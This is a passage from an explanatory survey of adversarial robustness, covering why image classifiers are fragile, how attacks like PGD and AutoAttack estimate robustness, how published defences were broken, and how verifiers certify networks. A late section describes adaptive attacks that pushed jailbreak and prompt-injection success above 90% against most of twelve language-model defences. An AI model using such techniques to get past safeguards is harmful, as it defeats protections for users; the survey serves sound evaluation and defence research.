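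In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on adversarial examples generated throughout training. They built new training images that kept only the features this network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way correctly classified 48.2% of CIFAR-10 test images under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original images. At a limit of 0.5, the figures were 21.9% and 0%. Changing only the training data therefore made an ordinarily trained network more robust. However, creating that data required a network that was already robust, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the method resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

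### Replies to Ilyas and colleagues

The online journal *Distill* published several replies, some of which tested the apparent meaning of the relabelling experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features, such as visible shapes. A linear model restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label set, so part of the original result comes from robust features. Goh compares this with an accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The same model scored 6.8% on the next-class set, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concludes that the next-class result stands.

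Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without perturbing any images. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, then trained a new network only on the 18,768 training images that the first had misclassified, using its wrong answers as labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the new network partly copies it. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replies that this supports their view, since copying can only produce an accurate network if the copied features are useful on real images.

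The most important reply is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For an ordinary attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. Training on the ordinary kind gave 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and training on the new kind gave 2.5%. The new perturbations apparently contained nothing useful about real photographs. This result also counts against the simplest version of Wallace's explanation, because the training labels for the new perturbations also matched the first network's answers.

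Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by nearly 0.9. But a network trained until it had memorised 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

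Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they meant only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. On that reading, the two sides largely agree. Fixing faults such as overfitting would remove some adversarial examples but leave those that rely on patterns that improve ordinary accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that Nakkiran's examples, from which a model learns nothing useful, are the ones that fail to transfer. A low transfer rate is poor evidence of robustness, since the networks that resisted Nakkiran's transferred examples had the same design and training data as the network that the attack almost always fooled.

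*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting their representations overlap.

### Errors in random noise

The linear example also connects adversarial examples to ordinary errors. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, and a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. Suppose also that the boundary of the error region is flat. Whether a copy crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This movement has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. Since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, the boundary is 2.33σ from the original image. For an error rate of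 μ, the distance is:

distance to nearest error = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a share μ of the standard normal distribution falls.

The noise vector as a whole is much longer, because it moves the image in every other direction too. Its typical length (L2 norm) is σ√n, or 28σ for 784 pixels. The nearest error is therefore 12 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues use the example of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the noise has a typical length of 5.54 and the nearest error is 0.23 away.

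Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula works for them. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then compared the predicted distance to the closest error with the smallest distance at which a gradient attack found one. The two distances were similar for most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The main exception was an adversarially trained network, whose errors tended to be further away than predicted. An attack can miss the closest error, though, so the distances it finds are upper bounds. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found an error of a different class at only 0.024.

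Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the error region. It implies that if a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies (with μ below one half), the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary gives exactly this distance. For the five networks they tested, the measured median distances were already close to the limit, so making noisy images more robust requires reducing the error rate in noise.

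The theorem applies to typical noisy copies of the image, not to the clean image. If a network is wrong only on inputs more than 29.6σ from a clean image of 784 pixels, it misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies. Most of the others are about 28σ from the clean image, so they are only about 1.6σ from an error, as the theorem requires. The clean image is 29.6σ from the nearest error, nearly 13 times the distance for a flat boundary with the same error rate.

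A real network can also depart from the flat-boundary pattern. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small L-infinity changes, apparently by rounding each pixel towards black or white. Its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Judging the two by their accuracy in noise would have wrongly suggested that the ordinary network was more robust to small adversarial changes. Ilyas and colleagues object that the noise account leaves the main question open, because it doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise.

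### Limits that apply to every classifier

Some researchers have asked whether the geometry of the inputs makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any imperfect classifier. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied inputs that are strings of n bits, with every string equally likely. The attacker may flip bits, and succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the new string. They proved that if a classifier has an error rate of 1%, an attacker can raise the error rate to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, and to 99% by flipping about 2.34√n. These constants hold for large n, and slightly larger ones hold for every n. With 10,000 bits, the attacker can reach 50% with about 117 flips (1.2% of the string) and 99% with about 234 (2.3%).

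The reason is similar to the one for Gaussian noise. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on the 1% of strings with the most ones. The number of ones in a random string averages n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2, so these strings have at least 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.16√n, more ones than average. A typical string is about that many bit flips from an error. An isoperimetric inequality for bit strings shows that this arrangement puts errors as far as possible from typical strings, so for any other classifier with the same error rate, a typical string is no farther from an error.

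Concentration of measure means that any set with a noticeable share of the probability is close to almost every input. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, give a resulting lower bound on adversarial risk that holds for any distribution. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest possible share of inputs that lie within ε of a set containing at least a share α of the inputs. A classifier with error rate α has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε). If h(0.01, ε) is 0.99, every classifier with a 1% error rate fails under attack on at least 99% of inputs.

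Whether this matters in practice depends on how concentrated real data are. Random bit strings are mostly meaningless, and Diochnos and colleagues say their results don't cover distributions that produce images. Images of real things may fall into separate clusters, and a classifier whose errors were all in one remote cluster would be hard to attack from the others. Justin Gilmer and colleagues, cited by Mahloujifar and colleagues, found a set containing 1% of the MNIST digits whose average L2 distance from all the digits was 6.59. The 2013 attacks on MNIST networks needed changes with an L2 norm of only about 1.6. If both figures use the same brightness scale, a classifier with a 1% error rate could in principle have errors about four times as far away as the ones those attacks found.

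Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a method for estimating h from samples and applied it to standard image datasets. In most settings, the best robust networks of the time made far more errors under attack than concentration required. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott and colleagues, 2021) refined the estimates. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), this strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability. The estimates show that a harder-to-reach set of errors exists, but not that any training method could produce a classifier with those errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness* also argues that a realistic limit has to take into account the labels, not just the concentration of the images.

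### From average error to worst-case failure

For networks with roughly flat boundaries, the formula for Gaussian noise shows that a low average error rate provides little protection. The table applies the formula to a 784-pixel image.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to nearest error | Distance as a share of typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 11% |
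| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 17% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 21% |

Reducing the error rate from one in 100 to one in a billion moves the nearest error to less than three times its original distance. If every test image were like the one in the last row, the average error rate in noise would be one in a billion. But an attacker who could make changes slightly longer than 6σ, about a fifth of the length of the noise, would succeed on every image, so robust accuracy at that size would be zero.

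Real error rates in noise are much higher than this. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and tested it in noise with σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the test images, it misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies. If the boundaries are flat, each of those images has an error within an L2 distance of 0.31, while the noise typically has a length of 5.54.

If we don't assume a flat boundary, the error rate in noise doesn't determine how far a clean image is from the nearest error. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest error could be 29.6σ away, as in the example above, or in a small pocket right beside the image. Testers therefore have to search for it directly.

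## How is worst-case robustness estimated by attacking a model?

Testers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack on each test image and counting the images that the model still gets right. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives only an upper bound, since a stronger attack might fool the model on some of the remaining images. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

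Only a stronger attack brings the estimate of robust accuracy closer to the true value; testing more images does not. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 40% and an attack misses a third of the fragile images. The measured accuracy will be about 60%. With 100 test images it could come out anywhere from 50% to 70%, and with a million it will be very close to 60%. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on a sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

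### One gradient step and many

The cheapest test is the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + e · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign function turns each positive number in the gradient into +1 and each negative number into −1, so every pixel changes by the full limit e. This is the most damaging change that an L-infinity limit allows for a linear classifier. For a network, however, the gradient describes the loss only near x. If the loss peaks at a pixel change of 0.01 and returns to its starting level by 0.03, a single step of 0.03 overshoots the peak.

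Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for both testing and training, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the update rule, which in the notation used here is:

dₜ = proj(dₜ₋₁ + a · sign(gradient of the loss at x + dₜ₋₁))

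Here a is the step size, and "proj" cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. The first perturbation, d₀, is random. For example, the limit might be 8/255 and the step size 2/255, with one pixel starting at a change of +5/255. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the first two steps take the change to 7/255 and then 9/255, which the projection cuts back to 8/255. If the gradient at that pixel then changes sign, the next step reduces the change to 6/255.

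Testers often repeat the attack from several random starting points and count an image as fragile if any run succeeds. This would help with model B from the two-pixel example, because a fifth of random starting points already lie in its failing strip.

An attack's success also depends on the loss it maximises. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes with 0.30 each. The model still answers correctly, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. This makes the model answer wrongly, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation, which fails. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found this pattern in an adversarially trained network, where some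 failed perturbations raised the loss as much as successful ones but spread the probability over several wrong classes. A margin loss avoids this problem. It is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, so it is negative exactly when the model is wrong.

### Minimum-distortion attacks

PGD needs a perturbation limit in advance. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation instead, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. For a target class t, it solves:

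minimise ‖d‖₂² + c · g(x + d)

where g is the amount by which class t trails the leading class, or zero once t is in front. The attack measures this in logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. Uesato and colleagues note that logits respond to changes in the image more linearly than probabilities do, which makes them easier for a gradient method to work with.

The cut-off at zero also keeps a large c from making the change bigger than necessary. Suppose that changing a single pixel by d leaves the target class trailing by 1 − 10d, so a change of 0.1 is just enough. When c = 0.01, the expression is lowest at d = 0.05 and the attack fails, but for any c of 0.02 or more, it is lowest at exactly 0.1. In the 2013 formula, the loss continued to fall after the label had changed, so putting too much weight on the wrong label produced a larger change than necessary. For real networks,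 Carlini and Wagner searched for a suitable c by raising it after a failed attack and lowering it after a successful one.

The attack gives an upper bound on each image's minimum distortion, and therefore on robust accuracy at every perturbation size. The search over c makes it slow, and testers who care about only one perturbation size usually prefer PGD.

### Combining several attacks

Different attacks succeed on different images, so a careful tester uses more than one. The table shows a hypothetical test of two attacks, A and B, on 1,000 images.

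| Number of images | Before any attack | Under attack A | Under attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 150 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 100 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 150 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 500 | Right | Right | Right |

Both attacks stay within the limit, so an image is fragile if either one breaks it. The model's accuracy is 60% under attack A and 65% under attack B, but only 500 of the 1,000 images survive both, so the estimate is 50%. Averaging the two accuracies would give 62.5%, and adding a weak attack would raise that average further. For example, a third attack that breaks nothing would leave an accuracy of 90% and raise the average to about 72%, while the per-image estimate would stay at 50%.

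AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, combines four attacks in this way, with fixed settings so that testers have nothing to tune. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) list the four in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with a cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss based on differences between logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest distortion that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients and changes randomly placed square patches of the image.

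The logit-difference loss avoids a numerical problem with cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change its predictions, but it pushes the probability of the leading class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The loss in AutoAttack divides one difference between logits by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels out.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench*, a public benchmark built around AutoAttack, demonstrates the combination on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 of them correctly. The cross-entropy version of PGD made it misclassify 19 of these, and a version based on logit differences then made it misclassify one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images, or 52%, correctly classified. Running each attack only on the images still classified correctly after the previous one saves time and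 doesn't affect the combined result. A plain PGD attack had left 58% of the same 50 images correctly classified.

A stronger attack lowers measured accuracy more for some models than for others. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images. Switching from 100 steps of PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 42.2% for the least robust network and from 63.9% to 62.3% for the most robust. The difference between attacks can be larger. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network ranges from about 60% to 48%, depending on the attack.

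### A substitute for the true risk

Uesato and colleagues argue that attack-based tests can mislead the people who design defences. They write L for the true adversarial risk and L̂ for the average loss on the perturbations that one particular attack finds. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity = L − L̂

Developers who adjust a defence until it does well in a test are minimising L̂. L̂ falls when the model has fewer failures, but also when the same failures become harder to find with the attack used in the test, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which has happened.

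Five published defences were retested with stronger attacks to see how often this occurred in practice. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | About 1% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
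| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | About 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | About 47% |

The denoising network, which cleans up each image before passing it to a classifier, had won a competition in which over 100 attackers knew nothing about the defence. Its designers tested it on adversarial examples made for the classifier without the denoiser, so they measured only whether those examples transferred to the defended model. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and ran PGD on the whole. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the original test gave a risk of 0.25 when the true risk was 1, an obscurity of 0.75.

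JPEG compression rounds values, so PGD has no usable gradient. PixelDefend adjusts each image over many steps to make it more like the training images, and the gradient shrinks almost to zero as it passes back through those steps. Uesato and colleagues attacked both defences with a method that needs only the model's outputs. It moves the image slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compares the two losses, and averages over many directions to estimate the gradient. They attacked random resizing by following the gradient of the average loss over many random sizes.

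They also attacked a detector that flagged images to which a generative model assigned a low probability. The detector had caught 99.7% of adversarial examples with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the attack searched for misclassified images to which the model assigned a high probability, the detector caught none.

Of the five defences, only adversarial training held up. The gradient-free attack alone left accuracy at 51%, higher than PGD did, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence, though "far from conclusive", that PGD comes close to finding the worst case for networks of this kind.

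Adversarial training can fail for the same reason as testing, because both use the perturbation an attack finds in place of the worst one. A network trained against a single-step attack sometimes abruptly loses its robustness to PGD while still resisting the single-step attack, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one of the strongest fast training methods avoids this in only about half of its runs.

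Xia and colleagues divide the error of an attack-based test into three parts. The search may miss the highest loss, an error that Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. The loss may not reliably indicate wrong answers, as in the cross-entropy example. The norm limit may exclude changes that people wouldn't notice, such as a slight rotation. A better loss function can eliminate the second part, but the other two remain in any practical test.

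### The record of broken defences

Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the main cause "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose designers all claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models the designers had chosen. The other two used forms of adversarial training.

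An attack designed for a particular defence is an adaptive attack. By 2020, designers commonly included one in their papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined from major conferences, even though most had already undergone some adaptive evaluation by their designers. People who have spent months building a defence may not be the best people to attack it, and they have little to gain from breaking it. There is also no general recipe for adaptive attacks, since each defence can defeat standard attacks in its own way.

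These results show that a high score in the designers' own test was weak evidence of robustness, at least for defences that did not use adversarial training. They do not show that every defence fails, because researchers choose to attack defences that look breakable, and adversarial training has kept most of its measured robustness under repeated attacks.

### Signs of a weak test

Some results are impossible or nearly impossible if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues proposed several of these results as warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues included them in their guide to evaluation.

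A single-step attack should not beat PGD, because PGD takes more steps and can reach any perturbation that a single step can. If it does, PGD's extra steps are probably following a useless gradient. Similarly, a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since an attacker with full access could ignore the additional information and run the black-box attack. A robustness estimate is also suspect if random perturbations succeed where gradient attacks fail, as they do on model B.

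Testers can also check how accuracy changes with the perturbation limit. An L-infinity limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so no model can be right about more than 10% of such images. An attack that leaves 40% accuracy at this limit has therefore failed. Accuracy should also fall as the limit grows. It should stop changing once the attack has enough steps, so if 1,000 steps give a much lower accuracy than 100, then 100 were too few and 1,000 may also be too few.

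The same reasoning makes agreement between different attacks mildly reassuring. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* reports that the two PGD-based parts of AutoAttack broke every image that the full suite could break, and describes this as consistent with usable gradients. But agreement can't rule out a failure that all of the attacks share. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, which shows how easily a tester can overlook such a failure.

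### Current scores

RobustBench deals with this problem by restricting which defences it accepts. Croce and colleagues require a model to have gradients that are generally not zero, to always give the same output for the same input, and to work without an optimisation loop. Random resizing and PixelDefend would not qualify. RobustBench's scores are therefore more trustworthy, but they don't cover the excluded defences. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

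The table gives the highest robust accuracy in RobustBench's published lists for four standard tests. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test | Perturbation limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

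Ordinarily trained networks score 0% on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. The best CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 rose from 59.53% among models from 2019 to 71.07% among those from 2023, and then to 73.71% in 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues set the record. Progress on the top score seems to have slowed since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 models that RobustBench listed for this test, and none was newer than 2024.

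The ImageNet list leaves out a higher result from Wang and colleagues, who report 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same limit of 4/255, on a subset of 5,000 images. Their network has a billion parameters, about five times as many as earlier robust networks, and they trained it on more than a billion images from the web.

Small differences in these lists mean little. The first two ImageNet entries are 0.12 percentage points apart, which is six images out of 5,000. The strength of the attack can also change the ranking. Bunzel gives one CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse, a robust accuracy of 75.28% and calls it the most robust, whereas RobustBench gives it 73.10% and ranks it second. Neither source explains the difference, but a lower figure would fit RobustBench's policy of preferring the most successful attack.

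Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. MeanSparse gets 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training. For ImageNet, Bunzel finds that the ten most robust models average 77.9%, about 13 points below the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. On average, robust CIFAR-10 models score 7.6 points lower than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

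A high L-infinity score also doesn't carry over to every other kind of change. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that benchmark, but L-infinity scores would be a poor guide to choosing a model for a camera that has to work in fog.

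### Images that also mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfectly realistic training images, it becomes:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert into a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. Their record-setting network used a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast extends the fitted curve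 by a factor of almost a billion in computation, and a better training method could change it.

They then showed people the images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that even people would label only about 90% of attacked images correctly. On the other 10% or so, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fit. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one image that had originally shown one.

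This is the opposite of the third error that Xia and colleagues describe. They assume that every image within the norm limit still looks like the original, and worry about imperceptible changes outside it. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right, a limit of 8/255 is sometimes too large for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. About 10 of the 26 percentage points that their network loses would then come from images whose correct label is unclear or has changed. Accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy as the benchmark defines it, but it may be lower than the model's accuracy on perturbed images that still fit their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend attacks that produce only such images.

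Salvatore and colleagues looked for a geometric reason why networks are still so much less robust than people. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network assigned to a given class with over 90% confidence, and estimated how many dimensions these images spanned. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional classes, though this correlation doesn't establish which causes which. Even the most robust networks had classes with far more dimensions than the photographs.

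Reznik and colleagues compared robust ImageNet networks with people directly. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four networks choose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick between the two classes. Each network agreed with people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches each person's choice, so the result shows only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resist small perturbations can therefore still draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do.

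### Tests of language-model defences

Safeguards for language models have also been tested too weakly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Many of those tests had reused fixed collections of old attacks or run general-purpose attacks with little computing power. By adapting their attacks to each defence and using large amounts of computing power, Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate above 90% for most of the defences. They checked every success by hand to exclude attacks that had only fooled the automatic judge. Their success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because they followed each defence's own test set-up where they could. They also deliberately didn't study how much effort each break took.

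Automated attacks are also less dependable for language models than for image models. Simple programs such as PGD find adversarial images far better than any person could, but Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. In their online competition, more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario compared, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. These findings date from October 2025. Some automated attacks use a language model to write their attempts, so better models may since have narrowed the gap. Where people still find more successful attacks, a success rate from automated attacks alone understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

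## What can be proved about worst-case robustness?

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes a model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, has found one. An attack can overlook an adversarial example, and a verifier can fail to find a proof that exists, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two results:

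certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose that out of 1,000 images, a verifier certifies 350, and 500 survive the strongest available attack. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 35% and 50%. The 150 images in between have neither a known adversarial example nor a proof of robustness. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can raise the lower bound. Mu and Lim observe that the gap is often large and that few models improve on both bounds, so they think the bounds offer little insight into true robustness. For some networks, however, the gap is now only about one percentage point.

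### Exact verification

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If we knew which ReLUs received positive numbers, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods could find its worst case quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

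In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid checking most of these combinations. Their algorithm searches for an input that breaks the required property, and allows candidate solutions to violate some of the ReLU constraints. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. They used it on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. Among other properties, they proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

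They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range. Checking a proposed input is easy, because it only requires running the network. To show that finding one can be hard, Katz and colleagues built networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

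1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, so its output can equal the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution.

The construction also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The formula Katz and colleagues give for this step doesn't work, because it accepts 0.5. An easy repair is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0, which only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy.

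A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP, which is still an open question. Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis supported a stronger argument. It held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, and the construction above would extend this to verification because it needs only about one ReLU per clause and a few per variable. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Hardness arguments that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but the NP-completeness proof never depended on it. The refutation doesn't provide a fast verifier, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can make the problem much larger.

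### Bound propagation

Most leading verifiers start with a cheaper calculation, which bounds the output of every unit over all allowed inputs. Take a network whose only input is the brightness x of one pixel, with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x)

Suppose the correct class leads the wrong one by 0.15 − h₁ − h₂. At the original brightness, x = 0.5, the lead is 0.15. The attacker may change x by up to 0.1, so the answer is safe if the lead stays positive for every x from 0.4 to 0.6.

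The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.1, so the lead is at least 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. It allows for both units reaching their maximum together, which can't happen because h₁ is largest at x = 0.6 and h₂ at x = 0.4.

Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping each bound as a function of the input. Between 0.4 and 0.6, each unit stays on or below the straight line that joins its two end values:

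h₁ ≤ (x − 0.4)/2

h₂ ≤ (0.6 − x)/2

When we add these, x cancels out and h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.1. The lead is therefore at least 0.05, which certifies the image. The bound is exact here. In a deep network, however, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up from layer to layer, so the final bound may be negative even though the image is safe.

The verifier can then divide the problem into smaller cases, a method called branch and bound. In the example, it could split the range at x = 0.5. h₂ is always 0 in the upper half and h₁ is always 0 in the lower half, so even the interval method gives a lead of at least 0.05 in both. Repeated splitting can still lead to 2ⁿ cases, but the verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bound is positive. All these bounds apply only near one image, so they are much tighter than the limit Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, which had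 to hold for every possible input.

### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems with the same time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within about two minutes each. The original attempts took days on some of these problems and never finished on others. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so NP-completeness doesn't make every such problem hard in practice.

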